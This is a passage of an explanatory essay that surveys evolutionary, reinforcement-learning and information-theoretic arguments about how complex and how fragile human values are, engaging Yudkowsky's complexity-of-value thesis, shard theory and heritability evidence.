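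The philosopher and economist Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objected that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore several relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that taking these ideas seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. This is a reason for caution about Robson's account of evolutionary history, but the statistical point about small samples holds for any animal that has few young and tries to learn from them.

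### Inherited and local information

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) gives the most general version of the economists' argument. It represents a long period of selection as a planner, called Nature, who chooses each individual's utility function. Nature knows that food is good, and the individual knows where the food is. The best choice depends on both facts, but Nature cannot pass its knowledge to the individual.

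Rayo and Robson think two simple solutions are unrealistic for humans. In the first, individuals would be born with all of Nature's information and would simply maximize their expected offspring. In the second, the utility function would take account of every local circumstance and reward exactly the right act in each one, making the individual an automaton. People are not born knowing, for example, that their children will be healthier if their partner's immune system is compatible with their own, although such partners do seem to smell good to them.

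Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, a third solution leads to the same choices. The utility function is expected offspring plus a term that depends on the individual's action and on Nature's information. In another invented example, an animal has to decide how much fat to store. The estimate from past winters is 10 units and the estimate from this year's weather is 4, but the first is three times as precise. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from the right amount, the best choice is the weighted average, 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5.

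The animal itself knows only about the weather, so it would store 4 units if it cared only about offspring. Rayo and Robson's formula for this kind of case is

*U* = *y* − [λ/(1 − λ)](*x* − *s*)²,

where *y* is fitness, *x* is the amount stored, *s* is the amount that past winters suggest and λ is the weight on the inherited information, here 0.75. The factor in square brackets is 3. An animal that maximizes this utility using only its knowledge of the weather stores exactly 8.5 units. It has never learned anything about past winters, but it has a liking for being fat.

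The extra term disappears as the individual's information becomes far more precise than the inherited information, and it dominates when the inherited information is far more precise. Rayo and Robson use this difference to explain why hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall. An inherited fear can be enough to keep hikers away from polar bears, since they rarely have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether they should depends on what they can see.

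In this model, an animal with intermediate wants chooses as well as one born with all the relevant knowledge. Rayo and Robson suggest that it may be "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", at least for hunter-gatherers, that we have the wants instead of the knowledge.

In both this model and Samuelson and Swinkels's, agents value reproductive success along with other things. Tooby and Cosmides thought that no human mechanism represents fitness as a goal. The economists' models explain why an animal would want things other than fitness, but not why it wouldn't want fitness at all.

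### Searching for the best reward

Computer scientists met the problem in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Somebody has to decide what earns reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a definition of the best answer. Take a learning agent, a set of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function that gives a score to its whole life. For each candidate reward function, let the agent live and learn in many of these environments and average the fitness scores. The *optimal reward function* is the one with the highest average:

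*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the history of a life spent learning from the reward function *r*, and *F*(*h*) is its fitness.

One of the candidate reward functions rewards whatever raises fitness, so by definition the optimal function can't do worse than this fitness-based reward. Finding out whether it does better required experiments.

The agent in the hungry-thirsty experiment lives in a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has food and another has water, and their locations change between lives but not within one. The agent can move, eat and drink. Eating stops its hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

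Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. A life lasted 75,000 steps. The best function had these values:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

An agent spends nearly all its time hungry, so the first two rows matter most. In those rows, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a thirst penalty like this, and performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04. With some other functions, the agent stayed free of thirst for much longer, but it spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

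Rewarding the relief of thirst helps because the agent must drink before it can eat, which is hard to discover when only food is rewarded. In that case, drinking brings no immediate reward. The agent has to drink by chance, walk at least five squares to the food and eat before thirst returns, and it has to do this repeatedly before its learning method connects the water with the meal. The chance that it is still not thirsty after five steps is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If thirst also lowers the reward, the agent gets useful feedback as soon as it drinks.

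The agent inherits a reward function that reflects a fact true in every environment, that relieving thirst is worthwhile. It learns for itself where the water is, which differs from life to life. Rayo and Robson's model divides inherited and learned information in the same way.

### Play, novelty and other indirect rewards

A further experiment produced something like play. The agent had to get food from two boxes, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for a closed one (−0.05), so the agent spent the first half of its life learning to reach and open empty boxes. When food appeared, it had already learned how to get it, while the agent with the fitness-based reward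 still had to learn.

A follow-up paper with Jonathan Sorg, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, contains the most striking numbers. An agent searches for worms at the ends of three corridors. It cannot see a worm until it reaches one, and when it eats a worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The best reward function gave a little weight to eating and a lot to doing things the agent had not done recently. These are average results for a life of 10,000 steps:

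| What earned reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (the agent acts at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating and doing things not done recently | 408.7 |

The agent that cared only about eating did worse than one that moved at random. It planned using a model of its surroundings that didn't record where the agent had already looked and predicted food where it had eaten before, so the agent got stuck. An interest in novelty kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor, although its predictions were just as bad.

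Researchers could instead add *shaping rewards*, temporary hints that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end. The follow-up paper argues that these are not enough, because their influence fades as the agent learns. The worm-hunter has to keep exploring for its whole life, and the best plan for getting food reward under its faulty model is a bad one.

There is also evidence that real animals enjoy exploration in this lasting way. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful. These observations count against an older theory, associated with the psychologist Clark Hull, that animals come to like exploring only because it has led to food or relief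 from pain. A liking that comes from association with food also fades unless food keeps following, and the liking for exploration does not. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself. For the argument about human values, this evidence matters more than the grid worlds because it concerns animals that actually evolved.

### When the advantage disappears

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the benefit of extra rewards depends on an agent's limits. They used the worm corridors again, but this time the agent could see the worm and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst starting point, it needed to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. For each planning depth from zero to nine, they compared a reward for eating alone with the best combination of rewards for eating and novelty.

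The extra reward helped a great deal at planning depths between zero and eight, sometimes as much as two additional steps of planning. It made no difference at depth zero, because an agent that doesn't plan cannot use any reward, or at depths of eight or more, because the agent could already plan its way to every worm.

Other limits on the agent gave similar results. One agent could not tell apart two squares in a dark room. When only eating earned reward, it kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because it expected to come out on the other, and it got 0.0138 worms per step. With the best reward function, which included a penalty for places the agent predicted badly, it took the long way round and got 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room. Almost the same reward function worked in a second environment, where a fan blew the agent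 away from the food.

These results complicate Yudkowsky's comparison between evolution and a human engineer, who would have given the animal the single goal of fitness. Sorg and colleagues advise engineers to give limited agents goals that differ from the engineer's own. An animal with several rewards is therefore not necessarily evidence of clumsy design. Yudkowsky could reply that an engineer would remove the limits first. The models support that reply too, since an agent with unlimited knowledge and planning, which no animal has ever had, would need no reward except fitness.

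The advantage of extra rewards usually shrinks as an agent's knowledge grows, but there are exceptions. Samuelson and Swinkels constructed a case in which the best correction is zero for a less informed agent but not for a better informed one. The best correction depends on how wrong the agent is in close decisions, and better information overall doesn't guarantee fewer errors there.

### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

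Singh, Lewis and Barto chose the fitness function by hand and ran the search through reward functions themselves. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) instead lets rewards evolve in a simulated population. The agents move around a flat space and gain energy by eating. Having more energy makes them less likely to die and more likely to reproduce. Each agent learns how to behave from scratch, but it inherits its reward for food and its reward for movement from its parent, with small random changes. Both rewards start near zero and can range from −10 to 10.

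After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all agents in all five runs of the basic experiment had a positive reward for food, in most cases above 4, although no one had programmed food to be rewarding.

The reward for movement was more surprising. Movement costs energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected agents to evolve a dislike of it. In three runs they evolved a slight dislike, but in the other two a strong liking. The researchers suspect that a liking for movement helps newborn agents, which have not eaten yet and have no other reason to explore. When the food moved periodically from corner to corner, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. When food was very easy to get, hardly any clear rewards evolved, presumably because agents survived regardless of what they liked.

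The five basic runs had the same rules and the same selection for survival and reproduction, but they produced populations with opposite attitudes to exertion. Even someone who knew the selection criterion and the environment exactly could not have predicted what these agents would enjoy. This slightly supports Yudkowsky's view that what a species wants is partly an accident of history, even if it is no accident that the species wants several things.

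### How many rewards, and whether they last

None of this work can show how many rewards humans have. Kanagawa and Doya's basic experiment allowed two rewards because they gave their agents two inherited numbers. The count also depends partly on how we describe the rewards. In the hungry-thirsty experiment, we could describe the agent as having one reward for eating and another for drinking, or as having a single table with four entries. Those entries aren't simply the sum of a value for hunger and a value for thirst, because thirst lowers the reward for a hungry agent but raises it for one that has just eaten.

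Researchers in reinforcement learning also disagree about whether a single number can represent every goal, for example when the options can't be compared. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that surviving to reproduce is a single criterion, yet organisms that meet it have evolved the ability to fly, see and hear. This supports the idea that one criterion can lead to many abilities, but it doesn't establish whether human behaviour has ten motives or several hundred.

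The models also leave open whether people would still want the objects of these rewards after thinking about them. Suppose the animal in the fruit example learns that the fruit is worth 0.05 expected offspring and not 0.02. Its pleasure of 0.03, which began as a substitute for the correct belief, remains, so it now values the fruit at 0.08 and will accept a climb that reduces its expected offspring by 0.07. The climb is a mistake in terms of offspring, though not by the animal's own utility function.

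People could react to such a discovery in different ways. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest treating a strong urge as evidence about what was good for our ancestors. A pregnant woman might reasonably trust her cravings for this reason, while most people should ignore the urge to put on 20 pounds before winter. They also remark that someone can enjoy sex without concluding that it must be good for them. A person who ignores the urge to gain weight gives up one want for the sake of another, such as health, while a person who enjoys sex in this way just keeps the want.

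The agents in these models can't do either, because the modeller fixes their utility or reward function in advance and they have no way to question it. The grid-world experiments also couldn't distinguish an agent that wants water from one that wants only the reward for drinking, since both would walk to the same corner.

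## How complicated human values are, and how much of that comes from evolution

Yudkowsky's thesis is about how long a description of adult human values would be, so counting inherited rewards would not settle it. How much of that length comes from natural selection is a separate question.

### Complexity as the length of a program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most the length of a translator between the two, which hardly matters for anything large. The first million digits of π look random but have low complexity, because a program of a few lines prints them all. There is no general method for finding the shortest program, and no general way to prove that a particular long string lacks a short one. Someone could therefore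 show that human values are simple by writing a short program for them, but people who think they are complicated can only give reasons to expect that no one will write one.

For values, *x* is the rule that ranks outcomes as better or worse. Yudkowsky's encyclopedia-style entry *Complexity of Value* (2016 or earlier) applies the measure to an AI that learns nothing more about humans after its builders finish it. The thesis is that such an AI would do acceptably well only if its goal contained a large amount of data.

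Yudkowsky claims that no short, usable goal picks out good outcomes directly. To make this claim, he has to exclude two kinds of short program. The first would simulate evolution repeatedly, produce a hundred billion intelligent species, and pick out one that resembles humanity. This might take very little code, so human values may have low Kolmogorov complexity in the strict sense. He rules out such a program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard whole populations of thinking beings. The second would find out what people want by studying or asking them. Yudkowsky calls these solutions "meta" and counts coherent extrapolated volition among them.

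Factual reasoning, by contrast, has a simple core. Much of it consists of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Selection favoured ancestors who could find fruit trees and recognize poisonous snakes, and the same core let their descendants discover general relativity. Yudkowsky thinks that values have no such core, so getting some of them right helps much less with the rest.

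### Frankena's list

The most direct evidence that human values are complex is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. Its 18 entries include health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation.

The values on such a list could still all reduce to one. For example, people might want freedom only because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky tests this idea by imagining an agent that cares only about happiness. If it could make only small changes, it might well give people more freedom, since that would make them a little happier. If it were very powerful, it would choose whatever produced the most happiness, which would be something like an enormous number of brains fixed at maximum happiness, with no freedom. So to check whether A is only a means to B, we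 can ask whether a powerful optimizer of B would still choose A after considering every alternative.

The test is useful because it separates goals that usually go together. It won't persuade a consistent hedonist, who approves of the happy brains and doesn't mind that freedom disappears. In that case, the test only confirms that the person's stated values are simple. But most people object, which is evidence that they want freedom for its own sake.

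Frankena's list is only about 600 characters long in English, but Yudkowsky doubts that a page of code could express it, because the words rely on what the reader already knows. The entry gives the example of explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a simulated world. The programmer objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something that did not follow from the earlier ones. Definitions would therefore take up most of the description, so the number of items on the list, 18, is a poor measure of how complex the values are.

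Information theorists write *K*(*x* | *y*) for the length of the shortest program that prints *x* given *y* as input. If *y* is everything an educated adult knows, Frankena's list may be a fairly good short description of human values, but Yudkowsky's thesis is about a machine that starts without that knowledge.

### The counting argument

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect complexity before examining any particular value. Most strings have no short description because there are too few short programs to go round. A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such strings. A program of 990 bytes has 7,920 bits, so there are only 2⁷⁹²⁰ of those, and each prints at most one string. The share of 1,000-byte strings that these programs can print is at most

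2⁷⁹²⁰ / 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 1 / 2⁸⁰,

or about one in 1.2 million billion billion. Including programs shorter than 990 bytes barely changes the result. Yudkowsky's figure is "fewer than 1 in 1024", which is true but a huge understatement. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, it is roughly the answer for a saving of ten bits, and a saving of ten bytes is eight times as many bits.

The correct arithmetic makes the argument look stronger, but the argument applies only to strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely. Few of the things people want to describe came about that way. Ordinary software shrinks an English novel to less than half its size because English has patterns. Human values came from selection acting on animals in a particular world, which may also have left many patterns in them. Treating a 1,000-byte specification of human values as a random string assumes from the start that values are hard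 to compress.

Evolution gives some reason to think that many independent accidents shaped human values, which the argument requires. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, populations under identical rules came to differ in whether they liked exertion, so a description of the agents in one population has to include whether they like it. An accident with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit to a description. A million independent accidents of this kind would add 125 kilobytes, but nobody knows whether human motivation contains that many or only fifty.

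So the better evidence for the thesis is that attempts to reduce human values to one principle keep failing. Yudkowsky mentions Jeremy Bentham, who tried to reduce them to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who tried to reduce them to finding better ways to compress sensory information. This evidence is reasonable but much weaker than odds of one in 2⁸⁰.

### Complicated values and simple futures

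Even if human values are complicated, the future they lead to might be simple. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a much stronger desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", a substance that does nothing except feel pleasure. As long as the alien can't do this, it behaves much like a human. If it passed its values on to a superintelligent AI, the AI would make the universe very simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

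Dai suspected that humans may be a little like this alien. Most of our wants don't grow much with the resources available. A person can enjoy only so many friendships, and owning a galaxy would not increase that number. If only a few wants keep growing, those few would shape most of a future with vast resources. An AI with just those values might give people nearly everything they want, and programmers might even be able to write the values by hand.

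Dai was unsure whether human wants are like this, and pointed out that the conclusion also requires the values to add together. If some value instead multiplies the others, so that pleasures are worth nothing to a person who has no company, the AI would need that value too, even if satisfying it takes very few resources.

In the discussion of Dai's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord questioned the step from what humans want to what is valuable. If value depends on human characteristics, it can be as complicated as they are. Moral realists believe there are moral facts. If those facts don't depend on human psychology, as some realists think, the usual preference for simple theories is a reason to expect value to be simple. Ord cited a survey in which 56.3 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7 percent towards anti-realism. Another reader replied that the gap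 was much smaller among specialists in the subject, at 42.5 to 38.2 percent. Ord's point limits what evolution can show about value, because the history of human wants is no evidence about value that doesn't depend on them.

### What a genome can hold

The size of the genome limits how much of this complexity people can inherit. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds at most two bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The genome has to cover the whole body, so the part concerned with motivation must be smaller.

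The shortest description of what is innate can't be longer than the 775-megabyte genome plus a description of the cells and womb in which it operates. But a brain can have far more structure than 775 megabytes could list connection by connection, just as a small program can generate an enormous picture.

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a post from November 2007, Yudkowsky tried to establish a much lower limit. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has kept one in eight. Each halving counts as one bit, so this is three bits of selection. Yudkowsky estimated that a whole mammal species gets about one bit per generation. Selection also has to remove copying errors, which occur about 10⁻⁸ times per base per generation. A severe mutation disappears almost at once, while one that gives each bearer a 0.01 percent chance of dying may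 spread to 10,000 people before it kills anyone. Yudkowsky reasoned that either kind takes one death to remove. One bit of selection per generation could then maintain at most about 10⁸ meaningful bases, which hold 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in an addendum that this calculation was wrong. A simulation he wrote to check it gave different results, and Dai, who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information selection can maintain scales with the inverse square of the mutation rate. According to the LessWrong wiki, this is because the animals that lose the competition tend to carry more mutations than average, so one death can remove many at once.

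The limit on the number of meaningful bases scales with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Suppose animals carry *N* harmful mutations on average. Individuals differ from this average by about √*N*, so if the worse half of the population fails to reproduce, the average falls by roughly √*N*. If there are *G* meaningful bases and the mutation rate is μ, each generation adds *G*μ new mutations. The average stays stable when *G*μ is about √*N*. Since *N* can't be larger than *G*, the largest possible *G* is about 1/μ². For a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, that is 10¹⁶ bases, over three million times the size of the human genome. The calculation assumes random mating and perfect elimination of the less fit half, so the real limit must be lower. But it shows that a 25-megabyte limit does not follow from "one mutation, one death".

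The amount of meaningful information could still be small. Humans have only about 20,000 to 25,000 protein-coding genes, and Yudkowsky recommended citing that finding and the biologist George Williams's arguments instead of the failed calculation. Watkins takes a more formal approach in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, treating selection as a channel that carries information into the genome and calculating the most it can carry under simple models of sexual and asexual reproduction.

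The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to Yudkowsky's post on another ground, that selection can put much less information into a genome than the amount that matters to the animal. He compared this to writing a program in which many bits appear at random, many follow from earlier bits, and the programmer has at most *K* chances to set a bit. Nearly every bit in the finished program may still do something. Yudkowsky replied that every base that matters still needs protection from copying errors, but this reply depends on the same faulty count of deaths.

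Both limits are too high to show that human values are simple. At 2,000 characters to a page, 25 megabytes would fill 12,500 pages, and 775 megabytes would fill nearly 390,000. But both figures are maximums, so they don't rule out that inherited motivation would fill less than one page.

Learning can add information that the genome never had. Yudkowsky accepted this in the comments on the 2007 post, writing that complexity starts to increase once the brain's neurons are exposed to the environment. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that the resources needed to repair errors limit how fast selection can move information from the environment into the genome, and that learning gets past this limit. But neither selection nor learning can make an organism more complex than its environment.

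### A few drives in a rich world

Learning may account for most of what adults value. In September 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*. The name echoes the inherited "thousand shards of desire" in Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, but in shard theory people acquire their shards during their lives.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, uses friendship to illustrate how people form values. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre becomes active, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. This produces a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in relevant situations. On this theory, adult values consist of many such influences, and people inherit only "crude, genetically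 hard-coded reward circuitry".

Turner argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes could not build in many adult values directly. It is hard to scan a trained neural network and find where it represents trees. Locating the concept of death in a brain is similarly hard, because a child learns the concept and probably doesn't store it in a predictable set of neurons. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear. Turner acknowledged that this makes it puzzling that people almost always care about other people, because by the same argument genes can't specify a circuit that detects and rewards thoughts about people.

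Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher whose work on the brain influenced shard theory. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, he uses rough numbers to describe someone who likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and 5,000 other things. There are not 5,000 genes for these likings. Genes that affect taste probably help explain the liking for the chocolate, and genes that affect the sense of beauty help explain the liking for the river, but a first kiss beside the river would also have made a difference.

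Byrnes guesses that it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal version of a program) to describe the innate reward system, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes and wants. Byrnes thinks the reward system is too complicated to call "crude", though much simpler than the desires people learn.

At 40 characters a line, 5,000 lines would be 200 kilobytes, less than one percent of the 25 megabytes in Yudkowsky's failed calculation. A billion lines would be 40 gigabytes, about 50 times what the whole genome can hold. If Byrnes's guesses are roughly right, most of the complexity of adult desires comes from learning.

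According to *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, the genome is so small that the inherited sources of human values can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector. A viewer asked whether a similar argument contradicts the complexity of value. The reply began by saying that the question needed at least one whole essay.

Part of the answer is that the inherited sources don't determine the result by themselves. Leaving out a small constant,

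*K*(adult values) ≤ *K*(rewards) + *K*(learning method) + *K*(experience),

and the last term can be enormous. Two people with identical innate rewards will want different things if one grows up in a fishing village and the other in a monastery, and nobody could work out the difference from the rewards alone. However, this formula gives only a maximum. If very different experiences tended to produce the same values, the description could still be short.

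### The evidence from heritability

Miller thinks shard theory leaves too much to learning, and compares it to the old "blank slate" theories, which accepted a few innate rewards and explained everything else by upbringing. Miller's main evidence against it is *heritability*, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences explain. A 2015 review of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 49 percent. Growing up in the same family usually had a negligible effect. Another review put the heritability of the five main personality traits at about 40 percent. Miller considers these traits partly a matter of values, since extraverts, for example, care more about social life.

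Heritability also often rises as people grow up, while Miller thinks shard theory implies that it should fall. Byrnes replied that we should expect a rise if people inherit different rewards. In Byrnes's example, Alice's innate rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas, but she never hears any during her sheltered childhood. She comes across them as an adult and finds them convincing. People with similar rewards gradually come to lead similar lives. Pope also saw no conflict. Pope had assumed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said that shard theory was mainly about how genes have this effect.

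We can't infer from heritability how many drives people inherit. Genes build hands with five fingers, but the number of fingers on an adult's hand has low heritability because most differences between people come from accidents. Conversely, Miller reports that values associated with political ideology are moderately heritable, but this doesn't require an evolved adaptation for voting. An average heritability of 0.49 is good evidence that upbringing can't give people just any values, but it is as consistent with ten innate rewards that vary in strength as with a thousand.

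Miller's reply to Turner is more persuasive. Genes affect how the brain develops, just as they do with the heart, and the variants that work well become more common. None of this requires genes to locate a concept in an adult brain. They can also rely on what every generation encounters. Miller credits Cosmides and Tooby with the point that genes needn't specify everything about space and time if every child grows up among objects that obey the same physics.

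The sexual aversion to childhood companions shows how this could work for a motive. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent "my brother", but they can link a lack of sexual interest to years of close contact in early childhood. Pope accepted that genes influence values and asked how they do it, given how hard it is to connect a fixed circuit to concepts the brain hasn't learned yet. Turner's argument therefore limits the *form* of inherited drives, which have to respond to cues that fairly simple circuits can detect, but it doesn't show that there are only a few of them.

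### Culture and common moral rules

Beren Millidge gives culture a larger role, arguing in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language. In this account, the cortex stores these concepts as webs of associations, together with a sense of how good or bad each thing is, and the inherited reward system helps connect them to behaviour. Millidge calls this speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong. If the main idea is right, a good part of what people value dates back thousands of years, not millions. Ideas such as honour or a fair trial developed through long arguments, and nobody could reconstruct them from what helped hunter-gatherers reproduce.

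Despite these differences in history, there is some evidence of widespread moral agreement. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory to distinguish the problems, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

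- helping kin
- helping one's group
- reciprocating
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting prior possession

To test this, Curry and his colleagues examined accounts of ethics in 60 societies, drawn from more than 600 sources. In Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry summarized the result by saying, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code."

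The study looked only for these seven categories, so it leaves out other things people value, such as music, curiosity and much of Frankena's list. Agreement between societies also doesn't show that the rules are innate. The theory includes cultural as well as biological solutions, so different societies could have arrived at the same rules because they faced the same problems.

The theory is also an attempt to derive many values from one principle, and Yudkowsky distrusts such attempts. It may explain well why people have these moral rules, but cooperation would be a poor goal for a powerful machine. A machine whose only goal was cooperation could replace humans with creatures that cooperate better, so cooperation fails as a goal for the same reason happiness does.

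People who approve of all seven rules still have to decide what to do when the rules conflict. A fixed order of priority would add little complexity, since there are only 5,040 possible orders and 13 bits can specify one. The description becomes long if priorities depend on the circumstances. Twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether a relative is a child or whether someone made a promise, can combine in about a million ways. Unless people's judgements in these cases follow some pattern, the description has to list them one by one. Its length therefore depends more on how far the judgements follow a pattern than on whether there are seven rules or seventy.

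### A few channels for motivation

In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026), Gunnar Zarncke argues that evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels that carry little information, so that tiny genetic changes can change behaviour locally. Without such channels, Zarncke argues, an observer would need an unreasonable number of examples to work out people's rewards from their behaviour. Zarncke is confident about the general direction of the argument but not about the numbers, and presents it only as a claim about the architecture of evolved agents, which AI systems need not share.

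Even if Zarncke is right, the description of human values might be long, because the brain could use a very complicated rule to reduce every option to one signal of how good or bad it is. Similarly, a teacher's mark for an essay is a single number, but a program that reproduced the teacher's marks would be complicated.

### What remains if most values are learned

If Pope, Turner and Byrnes are right, *Thou Art Godshatter* is mistaken about where most human values come from. Evolution would still explain why people start life with several unrelated rewards, but experience, language and chance would explain most of the detail in their values. A few hundred kilobytes might be enough to describe the inherited part.

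If more of what an adult values came from learning, the description of those values would be just as long. The fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument, that no short description captures everything people value, would therefore still hold, although evolution would provide less of the support for it. There would also still be good reason to doubt one-line goals, because shard theory does not treat the things people have learned to value as merely means of getting reward.

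If most of the detail in human values comes from learning, the claim that humans *share* a long and complicated set of values would be harder to defend. The shared part might consist of some innate rewards, a way of learning and a few rules about cooperation, while much of the rest would differ between people and cultures. Anyone describing "human values" in full would then have to decide whose values to describe, and at what age.

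The rival account also suggests a short, indirect recipe for human values, which is to build a learner with human rewards and raise it in a human society. Nobody can write this recipe down yet, because nobody knows exactly what the rewards are. If Byrnes is right about their size, the code for the rewards would be only thousands of lines long, and it would not require simulating all of evolution. But the recipe would produce one more humanlike individual, whose values would depend on its upbringing.

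## Whether losing one value would ruin the rest

The length of a full list of human values does not show how much damage leaving one out would do. A machine with nearly all of them might still produce a future with nearly all of their worth. Yudkowsky rejected that possibility in *Value is Fragile*, the January 2009 essay behind the fifth step of the argument.

### Three minds with one thing missing

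The essay's main claim is that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. If things go right, Yudkowsky expects a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects nobody alive today could understand, so he isn't asking for the future to look like the present.

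Yudkowsky's claim about fragility is that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless. He adds that "not every single blow" would do so, and gives three examples of omissions that would.

The first example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever.

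The second mind knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. It even feels that its experiences are always new.

The third, by contrast, makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

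These examples support the limited claim much better than the sweeping one, because they show at most that some omissions would be disastrous. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *In Praise of Boredom* conflicts with the sweeping claim. It names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and suggests that humans might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few things. A future run by those aliens would presumably have some worth, although they inherited nothing from humans. One reader noticed a similar conflict with Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, in which humans care what happens to alien children. The sweeping claim is easier to defend as one about probability. Yudkowsky puts it that way a little further on, when he says that without the inheritance the future will very probably be dull.

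### What evolution adds

Evolution is relevant to whether a mind that did not inherit boredom from humans would have it anyway or acquire it later. It does not help in deciding how bad a future without boredom would be.

According to *In Praise of Boredom*, boredom is another evolved drive, and people want novelty for its own sake. Only some kinds of repetition bore them. People don't tire of breathing or of living under the same laws of physics every day, but they do tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if a few pixels change colour. Yudkowsky's rough rule is that people should look for novelty at a level between basic things like breathing and general ones like learning, and that an activity is new if it teaches something. He doubts that the brain's circuitry follows this rule exactly.

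Another species could have a different threshold for what counts as a new experience. Aliens who counted a slightly different shade as new would seem to humans to be doing the same thing for ever. Aliens who got bored more easily than humans might look at one day in one person's life and ignore the rest of humanity. Their own civilization would seem chaotic to humans, because nobody in it would play any game long enough to get good at it.

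A superintelligent machine would use its existing goals to decide whether a change to those goals was an improvement. If they contain no objection to repetition, it has no reason to add one, so intelligence alone would not lead it to stop replaying one experience, even if people would find that pointless.

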